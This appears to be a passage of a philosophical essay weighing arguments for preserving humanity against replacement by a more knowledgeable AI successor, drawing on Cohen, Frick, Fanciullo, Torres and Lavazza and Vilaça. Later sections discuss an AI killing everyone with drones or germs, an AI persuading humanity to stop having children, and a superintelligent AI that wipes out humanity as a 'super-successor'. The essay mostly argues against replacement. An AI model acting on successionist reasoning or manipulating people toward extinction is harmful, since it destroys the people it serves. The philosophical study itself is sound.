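But a second valuable thing doesn't make the first one dispensable. A library that acquires a second medieval gospel book must look after both, even if the new one has finer pictures. Likewise, the machines would give us something more to preserve, and we would still have the same reason to preserve humanity.

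What would count as humanity surviving is less clear. In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns observes that Frick seems to treat humanity almost as a corporate body, separate from the people who make it up. Frick imagines a future in which each generation starts from scratch, with no idea that earlier ones existed. The species survives, but he thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" is gone.

This helps the successionist a little. If humans without our culture would be less than humanity, machines that kept our culture might preserve part of humanity. They could read Homer and continue our mathematics, which Frick's forgetful generations could not. But they would preserve only that part, and a successor that ignored our books and worked everything out for itself would not preserve that part either.

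Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard have a different reason for keeping humanity going. Fanciullo reports that they think letting humanity end would wrong people in the past who made great sacrifices for future generations, because those sacrifices are worthwhile only if the generations exist and have good lives. A successor could make some of these sacrifices worthwhile. An astronomer who spent forty years recording the positions of stars might be content for a machine to use the records. But someone who died clearing mines from farmland did it so that people could walk there safely, and machines could not take their place.

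### Cohen's bias towards what exists

In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen groups Frick with the Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen (1941–2009) because both can be read as treating humanity as an existing thing of value that we should conserve. Cohen was a Marxist who endorsed conservatism without giving up socialism, as Harry (2007) notes in *The Truth in Conservatism*.

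In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. He opposes the idea that things matter only as carriers of value. That idea implies that if beauty is what matters about a statue, we should smash the statue whenever this would let us make a more beautiful one.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, explain that Cohen has two main reasons for the bias. One is "particular value", the idea that when a thing is good in itself, we should value that very thing as well as its goodness. The other is "personal value", which a thing has because of its relation to someone, as a wedding dress does for the woman who wore it. Cohen also discusses, more briefly, the idea that we should accept some things as given.

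To illustrate particular value, Pugh and colleagues imagine that Michelangelo carved his *David* from a unique material and later realised that he could recarve it into an even better *Eve*. Even if everyone agrees that *Eve* would be better and that he would succeed, Cohen's view implies that he should leave *David* alone. It also implies that a painter should not scrape down a Vermeer to paint a slightly better picture on the canvas.

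The argument also applies to languages, though a language isn't a single object. Suppose linguists designed a language that was more precise than Basque and easier to learn, and Basque parents could bring up their children in it instead. Basque would still have particular value as a creation of many generations, which gives even outsiders a reason to want it to survive. It would also have personal value for its speakers, because their parents spoke it to them.

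Basque has changed a great deal over the centuries, and Cohen does not object to change as such. He wanted All Souls College in Oxford to remain "what (but not therefore exactly as) it is". Pugh and colleagues point out that the college has installed plumbing and electricity and is still All Souls. Similarly, Basque speakers can borrow words from Spanish and still speak Basque, but they would lose Basque if they switched to the linguists' language.

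Many people already take Cohen's view when it comes to species. Grey squirrels from North America have replaced red squirrels in most of England and Wales. The greys are bigger and cope better with British woodland, but conservationists try to save the reds rather than treating the greys as an improvement.

Cohen applies the bias to our own species too. Even if genetic manipulation could eliminate envy, he would not want to remove all our bad features, partly because they belong to the "package" that makes human beings the particular creatures we cherish. Pugh and colleagues note that one can defend human nature this way without claiming that it is the best possible nature. If evolution had made us very different, the same reasoning would have supported keeping that nature instead.

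They also raise an important problem for peaceful extinction. Existing humans are particular people, but future people don't exist yet, so there is nothing of theirs to conserve. If everyone alive today lived a full life and had no children, nobody would have destroyed anything the way the painter destroys the Vermeer. Cohen's argument applies only if humanity itself exists as something beyond the people alive today.

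The other examples suggest that it is. The last speakers of a language may live long and happy lives, but their language still ends when they die. A naturalist who mourns the last red squirrel is also mourning the species. But the comparison with squirrels limits what Cohen can show, since Shiller's token population of humans would be enough to preserve the species.

### How much knowledge would be enough?

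A review of Cohen's essay collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the bias as "non-absolute". According to Pugh and colleagues, Cohen accepts that a large enough gain could justify replacing something valuable, although we should still lament the loss.

Their example is a family with an old, arthritic dog called Jessie. A friend offers them Sally, a puppy who would be friendlier and could play with the children. The family shouldn't put Jessie down to make room for Sally. If Jessie were blind, deaf and in pain, it might be right to put her down, but the reason would be her suffering rather than Sally's charm. The example doesn't show that a puppy could ever be good enough to justify killing a healthy dog.

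Cohen never says how large the gain has to be, and in a passage that Harry quotes from an earlier draft, Cohen asks readers not to expect him to say how much weight the conservative truth should have against others. Pugh and colleagues report, however, that he always gives justice priority over the bias. Killing eight billion people for the sake of knowledge would be a monstrous injustice, so Cohen would hardly need the bias to condemn it, and the bias matters mainly in cases where humanity goes extinct peacefully.

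For illustration, let humanity have a value of 1, and suppose that Cohen would not let anyone replace it for a gain of less than 10. Suppose, as before, that a successor's knowledge grows in proportion to its energy, and that leaving us the Earth's sunlight costs it one part in 2.2 billion. If the value of its knowledge is N, then ending humanity adds N ÷ 2.2 billion. This gain reaches 10 only when

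N = 10 × 2.2 billion = 22 billion.

The successor's knowledge would have to be worth 22 billion times as much as humanity, compared with 2.2 billion times without the bias. The required amount is still finite, so an advocate who thinks the value of knowledge has no upper limit can say that some successor would eventually reach it. Cohen's argument can't rule this out, but it does mean the advocate has to show much more than that the successor's world would be slightly better.

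The advocate also has to compare different kinds of value. *Eve* would replace the beauty of *David* with more beauty. Replacing humanity with a successor chosen for its knowledge is more like grinding up *David* to make paper for an encyclopaedia, because it would replace friendship, music and family life with physics and mathematics.

If minds matter only as carriers of knowledge, as Cohen's opponent holds, then humanity's AI successor should also give way once someone can build a better one. AI companies already replace their best models every few months, and the successor might last no longer. The same would be true of its replacement. Anyone who wanted to keep the successor would need a reason to keep an existing mind when a better one was available, and humans could already give that reason for keeping humanity.

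### "They are us"

Critics of Cohen can say that he treats an ordinary bias as a principle, much as successionists say that Panickssery's refusal to swap family members for better people is only a bias.

Pugh and colleagues partly agree, since they suspect history matters more than mere existence. In a second version of their example, Michelangelo has enough material to make *Eve* without touching *David*. As soon as he finishes, he thinks of an even better sculpture that he could make only by destroying *Eve*. Destroying *Eve* seems much easier to accept than destroying *David*, because people have admired *David* for centuries and nobody has a history with *Eve*. If Pugh and colleagues are right, humanity would have a strong claim against a brand-new successor, but a successor that had lived among people for a thousand years would have a claim too.

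Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues from psychology that we become attached to valuable things in our lives, and that the pain of breaking an attachment gives us a reason to prefer the thing someone is attached to. But if the pain were the only reason, it would be a weak protection against an AI successor that could wait until people no longer minded being replaced.

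Cohen says that one reason to preserve human beings is that "they are us". Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, defend a version of this that they think avoids speciesism. They use Thomas Hurka's account of loyalty, on which we may favour people with whom we share a history if that history has produced something good. On this account, loyalty gives a man no reason to favour a clone of his wife who has all her good qualities but has never shared his life. The same is true of a former SS soldier and his old comrades, because what they did together was evil.

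Humans share a history in which they developed reason and self-awareness and produced science, art and a great deal of welfare. The 2016 paper therefore argues that we could save humanity instead of an alien civilisation that was objectively more valuable, "at least up to a point". It doesn't specify where that point is, so this view has the same gap as Cohen's. The paper also accepts that loyalty to humanity gives weaker reasons than respect for persons of any species.

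Loyalty has more force, though, when the superior beings don't exist yet, since we wrong no one by declining to make them. Frick and Cohen conclude that loyalty can give us a reason not to replace humans with superior posthumans, even if doing so would be better from an impartial point of view. The philosopher Robert Adams similarly suggested in 1979 that we may legitimately prefer that humanity continue rather than be replaced by a more excellent species.

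### Does it matter when humanity ends?

Humanity will end some day, whatever we do. In *On Becoming Extinct* (2002), the philosopher James Lenman argues that, from an impersonal and timeless point of view, it is hard to see why this should happen later rather than sooner. If the number of people who ever live doesn't matter in itself, a longer history isn't better just because it has more people in it. He also thinks human history has no natural shape, with a beginning, a middle and a proper end, so an early end wouldn't cut a story short.

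Lenman thinks we have good reasons to care about when humanity goes extinct, but only from the point of view of a particular generation, with its own lives, children and projects.

Frick's best reply is that we don't usually value things from a timeless perspective. Venice won't last forever either, but it would be strange to tell the engineers who protect it from flooding that the date of its destruction makes no difference. Valuing Venice partly means wanting it to continue to exist. Lenman could answer that the engineers also value Venice from a particular time and place. That may be true, but the people who decide whether to replace humanity will also be judging from a particular time and place.

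Lenman's argument doesn't help someone who favors a better knower over humans. If, from a timeless perspective, it doesn't matter how long humans last, it also seems not to matter how long a successor goes on learning. Someone who accepts premise 3, that more of what is valuable is better, can't also claim that more human history would add nothing.

The philosopher Toby Handfield agrees that our main reasons to delay extinction are partial and come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to eventually stop favouring delay and start favouring a quicker end. Our descendants could then face a tragic conflict between loyalty to their own people and an impartial duty to let the species die out. A successor that could use our resources better might make that conflict arise sooner, but only if impartial reasons were as strong as the successionist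 believes.

### Putting a weight on humanity

Fanciullo objects that nobody can say how much humanity's own value weighs against the welfare of the people in it. He compares various futures with a peaceful extinction. Extinction is better than a future in which everyone is miserable, but worse than one in which everyone's life is at least barely worth living. He then moves from one kind of future to the other by changing one life at a time.

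His futures contain indefinitely many people, but 1,000 are enough to show the problem. If a life barely worth living counts as +1 and a life barely not worth living counts as −1, then 500 of each give a total welfare of 0. If one good life becomes bad, the total for the 499 good lives and 501 bad ones is −2.

| Good lives | Bad lives | Total welfare | Better than extinction if humanity's own value is 1? | If it is 100? |
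|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 499 | 501 | −2 | No | Yes |
| 451 | 549 | −98 | No | Yes |
| 449 | 551 | −102 | No | No |

If humanity's own value is 1, it makes a difference only when the good and bad lives balance exactly, which seems far too little for something Frick compares with the wonders of nature. If that value is 100, humanity should continue even with 98 more bad lives than good ones. Fanciullo sees no principled reason to choose 100 rather than 10 or 300.

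Frick's defenders might say that the two kinds of value can't be compared so exactly. Perhaps neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, and one more good paper would not have made Einstein the greater. A future with slightly more bad lives than good ones might likewise be neither better nor worse than extinction. Fanciullo replies that a future with only bad lives would surely be worse, so the answer must still change at some point, and nobody can say where.

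He admits that he hasn't shown that humanity lacks such value. There may be a correct weight that we can't discover. He prefers the view that only the welfare of future lives counts, because its answers are always clear.

But they are clear mainly because he assigns the numbers in advance. In real life, we have no exact scale for deciding how much friendship makes up for a year of back pain either. Anyone who thinks more than one thing is good in itself has this problem, including those who accept premise 1. They can't say how many theorems would make up for one miserable life. If unknown weights are a reason to reject humanity's value, they are an equally good reason to reject the value of knowledge.

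### Wanting the best for our descendants

*Human Extinction and AI* (Lavazza and Vilaça, 2024) reports the philosopher Richard Kraut's view that the benefits of human life are so great that we should presumably keep humanity going indefinitely. It also reports Tim Murphy's objection that this reasoning "opens the door to the possible extinction of human life". If we ought to create people so that they can enjoy good things, and we could give our descendants better things by moving them away from human nature, we should apparently do that instead. Shiller argues for replacement in much the same way.

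Murphy also denies that the benefits of human life can be a reason to perpetuate it. What is good for human beings isn't necessarily good for bacteria or viruses, and there is no "master good" that all living things share.

Kraut's best reply rests on this second claim. If every kind of creature has its own good, and no common scale measures them all, then we can call a posthuman's good different from ours but not greater. Kraut could then hold that we should pass on human goods to human beings and that nothing obliges us to exchange them for another kind. Murphy could still press the point with goods that humans and posthumans would share, such as freedom from pain. But if the aim is to remove pain, we have reason to try improving medicine before ending human nature.

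Frick avoids Murphy's objection more simply, because he doesn't think we owe it to possible people to create them. Finneron-Burns shares this assumption, but Beard and Kaczmarek challenge it in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*. If Beard and Kaczmarek are right that extinction is worse because it prevents good lives, humanity's defenders gain an argument. Shiller gains one too, since the good lives not yet created include those of digital minds.

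### Heirs for an emergency

Lavazza and Vilaça think humans collectively have "absolute intrinsic value" because they are sentient, conscious and rational, and that we should protect them from extinction. They build on Kahane's point that humans may have most of the value in the universe if we are alone in it. But if climate change or incurable viruses made extinction unavoidable, they would want humanoid robots to succeed us and preserve as much of our value as possible.

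The robots would learn our characteristics by imitation, and an algorithm might choose which ones to pass on, because people would disagree and have little time to vote. The idea comes partly from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother hopes that a robot, Klara, can imitate her sick daughter well enough to replace her if she dies. Klara eventually decides that this would have failed, because what made the girl special was in the people who loved her. Her conclusion is close to Cohen's idea of personal value and suggests that even a perfect imitation of humanity would leave something out.

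Lavazza and Vilaça say that our heirs should be at least sentient or rational, which allows for robots that feel nothing. They see some value even in these robots, because the knowledge and skills they kept could be our gift to any aliens who reached the Earth. That seems right, but the gift would be valuable because the aliens could use it. If no aliens ever came, the robots would be like the unread library, even though they could maintain what they stored.

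Émile Torres, the philosopher who once supported Walker's proposal, objects to artificial descendants of this kind, calling the idea "digital eugenics" in a footnote to a 2025 article that sorts views about extinction by superintelligent AI. Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it involved suffering or early death. On "equivalence views", which Torres favours, nothing else about extinction is bad. On "further-loss views", the absence of humans afterwards is bad too. "Pro-extinctionists" think this absence would be better than our continued existence, though most oppose killing anyone to bring it about.

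The difference is clearest if we compare two of Torres's scenarios. In one, an AI kills everyone with drones or engineered germs. In the other, it persuades everyone to stop having children, and humanity dies out over about 120 years.

| View | The AI kills everyone | The AI persuades everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad, because of the suffering and early deaths | Not bad, if people chose freely |
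| Further-loss | Bad for the same reasons, and because of what is lost afterwards | Possibly very bad |
| Pro-extinctionist | For most, a terrible way to reach a better state | An improvement |

Frick belongs with the further-loss views. Successionists are harder to classify. Torres suggests that some of their ideas might count as pro-extinctionist, but someone who wants a better knower to replace us may think an empty universe would be a catastrophe. Whether that person prefers our extinction depends on what comes next, so a classification of views about replacement would also have to distinguish extinction with a successor from extinction without one.

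Vilaça replies to Torres in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments* (Vilaça, 2026), objecting, among other things, that Torres says philosophers lack a robust framework for the question without properly reviewing their work. Vilaça searched Google Scholar for both "artificial superintelligence" and "theoretical framework" and found 259 results. This is weak evidence, since a paper can contain both phrases and say nothing useful about extinction, but Torres made a sweeping claim and should support it.

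Vilaça also objects that Torres lumps very different movements together and relies on imagined machines when we should look for evidence of real threats. The first objection is fair if Torres infers what a whole movement believes from a few of its members. The second is less convincing, because Torres doubts that the scenarios are likely and uses them to find out what would be bad about extinction. A thought experiment doesn't have to be probable to do that.

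The third complaint concerns "digital eugenics". Torres has elsewhere described digital eugenicists as people who want to do away with biology altogether. Vilaça answers that the 2024 paper does not recommend this. It assumes that humanity is about to die out anyway and examines whether leaving heirs would be better than doing nothing.

Vilaça is right that this is a different proposal. A successor that replaces humanity has to make up for everything humans would have added. In the emergency, humans will add nothing more whatever anyone does, so heirs with any value at all improve on an empty world. Building the same robot could therefore be good in the emergency and terrible otherwise. Similarly, a dying mother who finds a guardian for her children is not doing the same thing as a healthy mother who gives hers away because the neighbours are better parents.

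The distinction is less secure when extinction is likely but not certain. Suppose that humanity's survival is worth 100, a world with only the heirs is worth 50, and we can either attempt a rescue or build the heirs, but not both. If the rescue has a 40 per cent chance of success, its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40, which is less than 50. Someone who simply maximises value would therefore build the heirs and let humanity die. Frick and Cohen give us a reason to attempt the rescue, because on their views humanity is a particular thing to save and not just one way of getting 100 units of value.

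Lavazza and Vilaça suggest preparing some heirs in case of a sudden disaster, so this choice could come up long before extinction was certain. People would have to make sure the heirs didn't take resources from the rescue and that nobody could declare the emergency early.

They also consider a superintelligent AI that itself wipes out humanity. They suggest that it might still be a "super-successor" because humans created and educated it, and they compare it to Cain, who killed his brother and still had descendants. Such an AI could preserve much of what we had learned. But in many countries a murderer cannot legally inherit from the victim, even if the victim's will names them and nobody would make better use of the money. An AI that caused the emergency would have replaced us, and it could not justify this by pointing out that the world would otherwise have been empty.
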